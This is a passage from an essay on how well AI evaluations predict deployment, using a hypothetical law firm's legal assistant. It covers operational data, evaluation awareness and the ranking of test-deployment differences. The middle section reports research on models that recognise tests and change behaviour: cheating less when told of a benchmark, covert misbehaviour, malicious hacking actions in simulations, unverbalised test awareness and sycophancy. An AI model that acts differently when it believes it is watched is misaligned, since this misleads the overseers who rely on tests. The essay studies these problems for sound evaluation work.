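Reynolds answers that after an update, the firm needs to re-examine only the parts of the argument that the update affects. If the supplier rebuilds the database index, the firm can keep its inclusion rule, its scoring procedure and probably most of its lists of controlling cases, and rerun the assistant. If the supplier won't say what has changed or let the firm keep a fixed version, the firm should approve a narrower use. He accepts that frequent updates may make the proposed use impractical.

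### Records made for another purpose

Real data can be accurate and still not support the claim. Lin and colleagues discuss California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated cars recorded their mileage and each disengagement of the automated system. Readers have used these reports to rank companies, but each company chose its own routes, vehicles and testing strategy. A company that tested on quiet roads could look safer than one that tested in city traffic. With federal crash reports, several reports may describe the same crash, some details are unverified, and the counts aren't adjusted for miles driven.

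The law firm could make the same mistake with its record of corrections. If lawyers log only the errors they fix, the log will omit the errors they miss, and the assistant will seem more accurate when its reviewers are careless.

Lin and colleagues accept operational data, but want developers to decide before deployment which claims they will later need to support, and to log the necessary information from the start because it may be impossible to recover afterwards. The operator still has a conflict of interest, since it usually has both the best data and the most to gain from a favourable result. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend open methods, controlled access for outsiders and independent replication where possible.

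### Learning from live use

The most serious danger is that people will use sampling as a reason to release a system and see what happens. Reynolds writes that doing this with a high-stakes system "simply relocates the cost of uncertainty", because the people affected suffer from what the evaluator didn't know. Even before release, an AI agent tested on live systems might leak data or damage files, so Williams and colleagues simulated the unreleased model's tools.

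A staged release limits the damage. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending only 5–10% of traffic to a changed application at first, watching errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and reversing the change if the results get worse. This works for faults that show up quickly in those measures. It might not have stopped the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which users in OpenAI's live test seemed to like.

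Background trials avoid most of the risk but not every ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent, since a system may produce information that doctors could have acted on. The firm also eventually has to let its lawyers use the assistant on real work to learn how carefully they review memos once they rely on it. It could start with low-stakes requests and have a second lawyer independently research a random selection of them before any memo goes out.

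## When the system being tested can recognise the test

A language model can pick up signs of a test from the text it receives, and it may behave differently because of them. This is hardly a concern for most technologies, since the water in a reactor test rig boils the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it. Real conversations make good test material for language models partly because they contain few signs of a test.

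This is a problem for anyone who relies on human judgement to choose which differences matter. Suppose the Ontario firm tests its legal assistant on invented files, in which the client is "Test Client Ltd" and the folder holds a single, neatly named contract. An employment lawyer would rank both details as trivial, because a termination clause means the same whoever signed it. But if the model takes them as signs of a test and checks its citations more carefully, the memos will be better in the test than in use, and the lawyer's knowledge of employment law would not help her predict this.

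"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to assume, that it is being tested. Researchers have found that models can tell tests from real use, that they sometimes say so, and that their behaviour sometimes changes as a result. These are separate findings, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of awareness across 37 open-weight models and found that only 1 of the 15 correlations between measures was statistically significant.

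### Telling tests from real use

The main study of detection is *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. *EvalDetectBench*, by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), reports that the best area under the curve was 0.83 overall, where guessing would score 0.5, and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline. Nayan and colleagues report that humans scored 0.819 on the chat conversations alone.

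Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because the transcripts differ and the choice of transcripts affects the scores. For example, in one experiment, every model judged real-use transcripts written by Claude models more convincing than those by GPT or Gemini models.

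Whether a model labels a task as a test also depends on what it is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motive behind some benchmark tasks, it labelled at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked where the same tasks came from, it labelled more than 89% as tests. Both answers are reasonable if a benchmark consists of realistic work.

Some apparent test awareness is only a response to format. Nayan and colleagues used a set of prompts in which exam-style and casual wording each appeared in both tests and real use. The best score for telling tests from real use fell from 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.622 on this set. One Llama model dropped from 0.644 to 0.491 because it labelled almost everything in a benchmark format as a test. Whether a model recognises the test or only the format matters less to an evaluator than to someone studying what models understand. If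 exam-style wording changes the model's behaviour, it is a relevant difference in either case.

### Saying so

Developers usually look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees with Astra. The model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

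The rate was much higher when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A year earlier, Anthropic had similarly declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

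A model can also learn to talk about tests without any training on safety scenarios. OpenAI and Apollo found that the share of o3's samples explicitly mentioning an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training devoted purely to capabilities.

A model's silence about being tested is much harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions tests in safety evaluations and in real traffic, but warns that a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. Researchers can look for unstated awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives figures for individual turns in the company's behavioural audit. In 6.5% of turns, the internal activity suggested awareness but the output did not mention it. Both showed awareness in only 0.3% of turns,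 so the output mentioned it in fewer than one in twenty of the turns with a clear internal signal.

### Behaving differently

The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from experiments that change the signs of a test but not the task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post about a few days' work, describes one such experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. Each model faced a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without this line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

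This result comes from one line in one environment, and telling a model about a test isn't the same as letting it work that out. The line may also have hinted that the shortcut was off limits. Even so, 27 points is a large change from one sentence, and an evaluator who had tested only Fable 5.1 would have had no reason to expect it.

Other experiments alter the model's reasoning or internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Apollo found that suppressing a model's reasoning about tests increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes a similar result from suppressing a model's internal signals for fake or suspicious content, though he says questions about causation remain. A model less alert to suspicious content might behave worse for reasons unrelated to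 tests.

Whether models behave well doesn't depend only on whether they think someone is watching. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and found that they complied with 18.0% on average when nothing was added. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, while adding a statement that the situation was real lowered it slightly more, to 12.2%.

Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. In a version whose rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates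 the danger. But a model that mistakenly believes it is in a test can cause harm in deployment. AISI cites earlier incidents in which other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated, then went beyond their instructions.

Several findings suggest that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models showed a compliance gap above 1%, and work by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that awareness had so far affected Claude Sonnet 5 only modestly. To check whether stated awareness explained Astra's improvement over its predecessor, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious misconduct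 flags, similar to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This check can't rule out an effect of unstated awareness.

Newer models may be more affected. Using internal evidence, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% figure to correct the audit's results.

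### Using the model as a source of differences

If a model responds to details that people overlook, evaluators can ask the model to identify those details. The Ontario firm could show its model pairs of requests, one from the test and one from a lawyer's real work, and ask which is the test and why. The firm would then change the cues the model names, one at a time, and run both versions of each request through the whole product. It should also run some requests twice without changes to see how much the results vary by chance.

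The firm needs to measure two things, how often the model labels a request as a test and how often the final memo is defective. They can come apart, as in these invented results:

| Cue the model names | What the firm changes | Requests labelled as tests | Defective memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client is "Test Client Ltd" | Uses an ordinary company name | 80% → 45% | 2% → 2% |
| The folder holds one tidy contract | Adds old drafts and emails | 80% → 70% | 2% → 6% |

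The name reveals the test but has no visible effect on the memos. The tidy folder matters more, although the firm can't tell whether clutter makes the model less suspicious or just makes the task harder. Either way, the firm should test with cluttered folders. It would need several hundred memos of each kind to distinguish 2% from 6% reliably. Finally, it should change all the cues together, because one may have an effect only when another is present.

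Experiments have found that models can recognise tests from cues that few people would have ranked highly. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which direct a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness of being tested even in capable models. The plausibility of the task also mattered more than the realism of the surrounding scenario, so adding convincing emails might help less than making the task more plausible.

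The model's list of cues will be incomplete, though. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program uses) more often in tests than in real use. They then resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65 points. This shows that a model can act on a cue without mentioning it, but because the researchers trained the models to behave differently in tests, it doesn't show how often ordinary models do this.

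*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a related mismatch in six ordinary open models. The models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, but the prompts with the most test-like activity were hardly more likely than others to make a model mention a test. A model can also name a cue that had no influence on it, or use words that a search for "test" would miss, as when OpenAI found o3 calling its overseers "watchers" and its grading a "scoreboard". The reasons a model gives are therefore hypotheses to test, like an expert's suggestions, and people still have to decide which outcome to measure.

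### Should evaluators try to make tests unrecognisable?

Some researchers would remove the problem by making tests indistinguishable from real use. Ivanov argues that it would be acceptable for models to always suspect a test, even in deployment, as long as they can't tell which situations are tests. He reports that models could not distinguish production data from the tests he built for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own goals.

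Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence for this position in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They studied the requests that the coding assistant Claude Code sends to its model, and built a test environment that imitated the assistant's tools and instructions. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in it, most models did worse than chance at distinguishing the results from real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time.

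The same environment was much less convincing when the task offered a chance to sabotage safety research. The models' reasoning often described the situation as unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues accept that this may be partly unavoidable, because models rarely do such high-stakes work today. They argue that if these tasks later appear in deployment, the tasks will look just as suspicious, so the test will still be representative. This is a good argument, but it holds only if the real situations resemble the invented ones, and nobody has yet seen a real one to compare.

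Sceptics also doubt that tests can stay realistic. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled some of its training material, and the rate at which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the later stages of training. If developers keep training models on material like their tests, each new test will be easier to recognise.

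Verifying that a test seems realistic to the model may be the hardest part. Evaluators mainly do this by asking models, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the models answer honestly. They also found that questions that reveal awareness in one model can do little better than chance with another, so when a model appears not to recognise a test, evaluators may just have asked the wrong questions. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol compare Astra's simulated coding sessions with real ones, and Sol mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to chance. But Astra is more capable than Sol and might detect differences that Sol missed.

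An alternative is to aim for what cheema calls evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's published principles for Claude already encourage this. An invariant model could recognise every test without distorting the results. Evaluators can look for failures of invariance by adding an obvious sign of a test, as peralice did. If the model's behaviour changes, it isn't invariant. If its behaviour stays the same, it may be invariant, or it may have suspected a test all along. To tell these apart, evaluators still need a version realistic enough that the model believes it is real.

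*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of mitigation: making test environments more like deployment, limiting what models learn about evaluations during training, and suppressing awareness during tests. OpenAI warns that training directly against reasoning about oversight may only teach a model to hide that reasoning.

Evaluators could settle much of the dispute by building tests of varying realism, using each to predict a new model's misbehaviour, and comparing the predictions with what happens after release. If the tests that models find hardest to recognise give the best predictions, and continue to do so for later models, evaluators can make tests realistic enough to be useful. If the predictions get worse as models get better at detecting tests, the sceptics are right. Williams and colleagues' forecasts for ChatGPT show that this method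 is practical for common faults.

Sabotage should be too rare in deployment to provide a comparison with tests. Instead, one team could train a model to misbehave only when it sees no signs of a test, and a second team, unaware of which signs the model uses, could try to catch it. If the second team repeatedly failed, that would be strong evidence against realistic tests. Success would be weaker evidence in their favour, because a model that had learned the same habit without anyone intending it might rely on signs that neither team had thought of.

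## Which differences should be investigated first, and who decides

An evaluator who consults lawyers, reviews past failures and questions the model itself will find far more differences than she can test, and her sources will disagree about which to test first. At the Ontario firm, an employment lawyer might start with the missing contract terms, while someone who studies evaluation awareness might start with the name "Test Client Ltd".

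Evaluators can rank candidate differences by whether testing them would change a decision, by how much of the gap between benchmark and deployment each one explains, by severity and likelihood, or by the results of small trials.

### Would the result change the decision?

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, start from the decision that a benchmark is supposed to support. The benchmark results are enough to make that decision only if the same decision is always correct for systems with identical results. If even two systems have identical results but different correct decisions, evaluators haven't measured something they need.

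Suppose the firm has tried two assistants and will approve an assistant only if fewer than 3% of its final memos contain a substantive defect. The figures are invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90% | 90% |
| Score when questions contain typing errors | 84% | 84% |
| Controlling cases found by the search | 97% | 70% |
| Defective final memos | 2% | 8% |
| Correct decision | Approve | Reject |

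The benchmark can't distinguish between the two assistants, so the firm needs a new measurement. The firm should test the search first, because that would help it choose between them. Testing for typing errors would not help, since they lowered each assistant's score by six points.

Mansouri and Arai also give a formula for what a further measurement is worth. If evaluators have already made the measurements *U*, the value of adding measurement *q* is

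*EVI(q | U)* = *R(U)* − *R(U, q)*,

where *R* is the expected loss from the best decision they can make with that information. Say the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that an assistant's search is too poor to rely on. Approving a bad assistant would cost $100,000, and rejecting a good one would waste $20,000 in possible savings. Without a test, approval has an expected loss of $30,000 and rejection one of $14,000, so the firm should reject. A perfect test would remove that loss, so it is worth up to $14,000. If the chance of a poor search were only 1%, the firm should approve without a test, at an expected loss of $1,000, and the same test would be worth no more than that. A test that couldn't change the decision is worth nothing, however large the effect it measures.

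The pair test is too strict to rank differences by itself, because a single exception fails it. In Tox21, a set of toxicology results, the results of seven laboratory assays did not determine the result of an eighth for 97.9% of compounds. But predicting the most common result among compounds with the same seven results was wrong only 1.19% of the time. The formula is more useful because it accounts for how often a wrong decision would occur and how serious it would be.

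Mansouri and Arai tested their approach on a materials database by having several methods choose one extra measurement before seeing the answers. Their method chose a measurement that settled 72.0% of cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54%. Two rival methods chose one that settled 15.1%, with wrong decisions in 3.69%. The choice was easy, though, because the only two options were a second calculation of the property in question and the original benchmark property with random noise added. None of the data came from language models. A firm considering a single product also has no second system to compare it with, so it has to imagine one and judge whether such a system could exist.

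### Dividing the gap among assumptions

Evaluators can also ask how much of the difference between benchmark and deployment performance each assumption explains. Raman and colleagues write this as

*R<sub>D</sub>* − *R<sub>B</sub>* = Σ<sub>a</sub> Γ<sub>a</sub>,

where *R<sub>B</sub>* is performance on the benchmark, *R<sub>D</sub>* is performance in deployment, and Γ<sub>a</sub> is the part of the gap that they attribute to assumption *a*.

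They applied it to the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, where accuracy in identifying conditions fell from 95% to 34% once people used the models. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with messages written by patients lowered accuracy to 83%, and allowing a conversation of several turns lowered it further to 64%. They attributed the remaining 30 points to assumptions about outcomes, such as whether people act on the model's answers.

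By this calculation, conversation (19 points) matters more than patients' wording (12 points). But the shares depend on the order in which evaluators make the changes. The right-hand column below uses an invented figure of 90% to show what might have happened in the opposite order.

| | Wording changed first | Conversation changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 95% | 95% |
| After one change | 83% | 90% |
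| After both changes | 64% | 64% |
| Share for wording | 12 points | 26 points |
| Share for conversation | 19 points | 5 points |

A doctor puts all the important facts in the first message, so a longer conversation lowers the score only slightly. A patient leaves some out, and the model then has to ask for them. Most of the drop in score occurs only when evaluators both replace doctors with patients and lengthen the conversation. If they make these changes one at a time, the second will appear to cause most of the drop. The total drop is 31 points in either order, but the order determines which change ranks first.

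Financial forecasters have the same problem when they explain why two runs of a forecast differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends using Shapley values to average each change's effect over every order, as in the brain-scan example. Here that would give 19 points to wording and 12 to conversation. But the average doesn't show that the changes interact, which may be what an evaluator most needs to know. It also requires a result for every combination of changes, so ten assumptions would require 1,024 results.

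Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters and offer the shares only as a rough ranking. They suggest that an assumption is robustly important if its share is large in several orders, but they calculated shares for only one order. The last 30 points are what was left over, so they would include the effect of any assumption nobody had considered.

A bigger limitation is that nobody can divide the gap between test and deployment performance before knowing how the system performs in deployment. For a new system, Raman and colleagues would first test the assumptions that need only a small sample of real conversations. Experts would then rank the assumptions about what people do after a conversation, and researchers would test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials. Sometimes the deployer can make an assumption true instead of testing it, for example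 by reminding patients to follow the advice.

### Severity and likelihood

Safety engineers usually rank risks by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version for general-purpose AI in which assessors score each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiply the scores. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which is common in engineering and hospitals, adds a third score for how hard the failure is to detect. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* scored all three from 1 to 10 and looked further at failures whose product was at least 100, a cutoff chosen partly to keep the number of failures manageable.

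*AI Mismatches* (2025) argues that frequent mild errors may be acceptable in translation, but severe errors that are hard to detect and correct can make an application unworkable. The firm should therefore give missing cases more weight than invented citations, which reviewers catch more easily.

The multiplication is harder to defend because the scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. An American military risk matrix would arguably rate the first as medium and the second as high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper recommends estimating actual quantities, with ranges to show the uncertainty.

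Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared such scores with three years of incident reports. Two teams of hospital staff had scored possible failures in the use of two antibiotics. Neither their severity scores nor their likelihood scores correlated significantly with those in the reports. The teams expected most failures at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly thought they would recur about once a year. Only 22 incidents qualified for the comparison, and hospital staff don't report everything, so the study is weak evidence that the teams were wrong, but it gives no reason to trust their ranking.

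For a difference between test and deployment, "likelihood" also combines two quantities, how often the condition arises and how much it raises the chance of failure when it does. Suppose 60% of the firm's requests contain typing errors, which raise the defect rate by half a percentage point, and 2% concern old contracts, which raise it by 50 points. In 1,000 requests, typing errors cause 3 extra defective memos and old contracts cause 10. The firm can count both kinds of request in its log before running any test, so it only has to guess their effect on the defect rate. It should still consider rare but catastrophic failures separately, because no plausible number of extra typing errors would do as much harm as ruining one client.

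### Screening by deliberate variation

Evaluators can replace some of these guesses with quick trials. Engineers who work with complicated simulations often use the Morris method, which varies one input at a time from several starting points and records how much the output changes. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) explains that the method sorts inputs into those with negligible effects, those with large and steady effects, and those whose effects are non-linear or depend on other inputs.

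The firm could take 20 old requests and alter eight features of each, one at a time, for example by removing a contract term or adding irrelevant cases. With the unaltered version, that makes nine memos per request, or 180 in all. Generating the memos takes little computing, but lawyers have to score them. As with the test cues, the firm should also rerun some requests unchanged.

The obvious way to summarise the results is to compare average scores, but averages can hide large changes. Suppose one item's success rate rises by 0.20 and another's falls by 0.20. If *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the change on item *i*, the net change is

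(1/*N*) Σ *δ<sub>i</sub>* = (0.20 − 0.20)/2 = 0,

while the average size of the change is

(1/*N*) Σ |*δ<sub>i</sub>*| = (0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.20.

Users of the Morris method average absolute effects for this reason, according to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020).

Real evaluations also contain changes that cancel out. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks, asking each question 20 times with a long string of meaningless made-up words in front of it and 20 times without. Reynolds calculates that across the 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.0068 and the median item-level change was 0.0678. An evaluator who looked only at average scores would have seen a change of less than one percentage point and probably removed irrelevant text from the list of differences to investigate.

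Part of the item-level change is chance, since a model asked the same question 20 times won't always give the same answer. After Zhang and colleagues correct for this, the median item-level change is about 0.04, still roughly six times the net change. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its corrected item-level change on one benchmark fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. But higher reasoning settings did not remove the problem in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and performance on some questions still got much worse.

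On two of the benchmarks, the researchers found no correlation between the questions affected in one model and those affected in another. The firm therefore can't use a list of affected questions from tests of a different model.

Gains and losses also offset each other when developers change the system itself. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), rewriting the prompt for a test on the hearsay rule changed the net number of correct answers by one, but 13 to 17 answers, about a third of the test, changed between right and wrong. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compared models with smaller, compressed versions and found that the median item-level change was 5.4 times the median net change. However, when *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two models, 79% of items for Llama and 72% for Qwen showed no reliable change. The items that did change tended to change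 a lot, in both directions.

Whether hidden changes matter depends on the target claim. Gains and losses cancel if the firm cares only about the overall defect rate and its requests resemble the test items. They don't if the items that got worse are more common at the firm than in the test, or if errors on those items do more harm.

Screening also misses failures that occur under both conditions. If the search omits the same controlling case with and without the irrelevant text, the measured change is zero. Reynolds gives the example of 100 items whose scores don't change, although ten have a high expected loss under both conditions. The firm should therefore look at how bad the results are as well as how much they change.

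If these methods give different rankings, the firm should use the ranking based on the decision it has to make, because the value of a test already depends on how likely, severe and large an effect is. The other methods are mainly ways to estimate those three things.

### Who can observe what

Someone also has to make the measurements, and no single organisation can make them all. Reynolds divides the work roughly as follows.

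| | Can observe | Usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The exact model version, its results on each test item, known failures, what an update changed | The firm's requests, its lawyers' reviews, what happens to the memos |
| Deployer | Its own requests, the controlling cases for each, corrections made in review, defects that reach a client or court | How the model was trained, or what changed in an unannounced update |
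| Independent evaluator | Both sides, if both give access | The model's history or the firm's working habits, if they don't |

Each side therefore needs information from the other. The firm needs to know about updates and to see test results detailed enough to show where errors cluster. It can't see this if the developer publishes only an average. The developer needn't publish everything, though, because it could give an auditor controlled access instead. The developer needs to hear about failures that its tests didn't include. Reynolds holds developers responsible for the uses they advertise and for failures they could have foreseen, and deployers for the decisions they make.

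Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome. Suppose a memo omits a case and a dismissed employee accepts too small a settlement. She and the firm may never find out. Reynolds says that a claim about consequences for clients is then not ready for testing, and he considers it a defect in the argument that nobody can supply the evidence. The firm could find a way to observe the outcome, for instance by having an outside lawyer review a sample of closed files. Otherwise it should limit its claim to the quality of the memos.

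Narrowing the claim avoids overstatement, but it can also distort the ranking of differences. If evaluators investigate only differences whose effects somebody already records, they will tend to leave out those that could harm people outside the firm. The firm should keep these differences on the list and mark them as untested.

### Experts or the people who bear the harm?

Letting experts set the order makes the most sense when the question is factual. Employment lawyers know how often the outcome depends on a missing contract term, and engineers know which parts of the product an update affects. A client can't estimate either. People who have suffered one kind of failure may also rank it too high because they remember it vividly, and testing for a rare problem leaves less time to test for common ones.

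But experts can be wrong about the facts too. Both teams in Shebl and colleagues' study overlooked omitted doses, the failure that appeared most often in the incident reports they had missed. A consultant who was on neither team thought some failures deserved a much higher priority. These errors don't by themselves justify putting patients in charge, because adding more professionals might have corrected them.

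The better argument for giving priority to the people who bear the harm is that severity isn't purely factual. The 3% limit on defective memos is a choice about how much error to accept. So is the rule, in Reynolds' version of the case, that one citation leading nowhere in a final memo disqualifies the assistant for that kind of request. Reynolds leaves these choices to the firm and says they can't be settled by evidence about performance. But the firm gains the time the assistant saves, while the client bears much of the loss from a missing case. If the firm alone decides how bad that loss is, it has a reason to rank the search too low.

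It is sensible for experts to estimate how often a difference matters and for the people who would be harmed to have the main say on how much harm is tolerable. This won't settle every dispute, since some clients would accept a slightly riskier memo for a lower fee and others would not. People also can't weigh a harm that nobody has explained to them. And if experts think a difference is very unlikely to matter, they could keep it at the bottom of the list forever, however severe others think the harm would be. The firm could guard against this by reserving one or two tests for differences that clients choose, even when its experts expect to find nothing.

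### How to tell whether one ranking method is better

Two methods that produce different rankings can't both be right about what to test first, but it is difficult to find out which is better. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) point out that if safety improves after a risk analysis, the analysis may not be the cause, and that nobody has a full list of the true risks to compare it with. They therefore measured agreement between two matched groups of staff, though even close agreement would not have shown that either group was right. The groups came from the same blood-thinner service and used different methods. They found 61 and 72 risks, but fewer than half of each group's risks appeared on the other's list.

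Later incidents provide a more direct check. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a radiotherapy centre found that its analysis had not anticipated 13 of 38 incidents. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a system that links incident reports to the original ranking so that staff can correct its scores.

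AI evaluators could run a stronger test of ranking methods because they can easily rerun a system under many conditions. They would give several teams the same list of 40 differences for one system and randomly assign each team a ranking method. Each team would commit to its top five before seeing any results. A separate group would then test all 40 and measure which ones changed the deployment decision or caused the most harm. The best method would be the one whose top five most often prevented a wrong decision with the same amount of testing. It should also beat five differences drawn at random, since otherwise it wouldn't justify the time spent on ranking.

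The evaluators would have to repeat this for many systems, because a method could do well on one list by luck. If testing all 40 is too expensive, they should test every team's top five and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, they would never discover an important difference that every team had ranked low.

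## Can a list of differences be known to be complete?

Evaluators can only rank the differences they have listed, so one that nobody has thought of never gets tested, however much harm it could do. People who doubt that a list is complete may be making any of three claims:

- Nobody can prove that a list of differences is complete.
- Lists usually leave out something important.
- Evaluators can estimate how much a list leaves out.

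These claims need separate arguments. A list could be complete even if nobody can prove it, and evaluators might know that a list has gaps without knowing how large they are.

### Why nobody can prove it

An evaluator would need a fixed set of differences to check a list against in order to prove it complete. No such set exists, because the number of differences depends on how finely someone describes the two settings, and a list that is complete at one level of detail is incomplete at the next. At the Ontario law firm, "the product has to search for cases" is one difference. An engineer could split it into the age of the database index, the wording of the search and the number of results the model reads, and then split the age of the index by court.

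An evaluator can make a list exhaustive by definition. Every difference either involves the search or doesn't, so a list with the entries "search" and "everything else" omits nothing. But headings this broad don't help her decide what to test. For example, the heading "conditions" covers the file format that ruined the Toronto kidney model's predictions, but few people reading that heading would have thought to check the file format.

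An evaluator can prove that a list of differences is complete for a small closed system. A device with six on/off switches has 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 settings, and an engineer can test them all. Even then, the proof covers only the switch settings, not other conditions such as the room temperature or who presses the switches.

In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to expect gaps. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for example, supposed that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that pass to its offspring.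 According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from a common source. Goodman's emerald example shows that rival descriptions always exist in principle, but Stanford's cases involve rivals that able people would have taken seriously if they had thought of them.

An evaluator who has refuted forty doubts about a system is in a similar position to those scientists, because the doubt that matters may be one the evaluator hasn't thought of. Stanford's argument depends on a track record, so it is weaker in fields where people have stopped being surprised, but fairly strong for language models, which still surprise the people who build them. The argument also doesn't show that an overlooked difference matters. If scientists overlook the right theory, the one they accept is wrong, but an evaluator can overlook a difference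 that is harmless.

### The car that won't start

An "everything else" entry is useful if it reminds people that the list has gaps. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people allow enough for what such an entry covers. A fault tree is a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes on branches below. The tree in the study showed why a car might fail to start, with six branches for specific causes and a seventh for "all other problems".

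Some participants saw the whole tree, while others saw one of two versions with three branches missing. Everyone read a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. People who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems".

The researchers also ran the experiment with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. The figures below come from their later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

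| Participants | Missing branches | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first pruned tree should have moved 39 points to "all other problems" but moved only about 6. The mechanics should have moved 38 but moved about 16. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share and the students moved 16%. Still, the mechanics left out more than half of what they should have added, and only 29 of them took part across the two versions.

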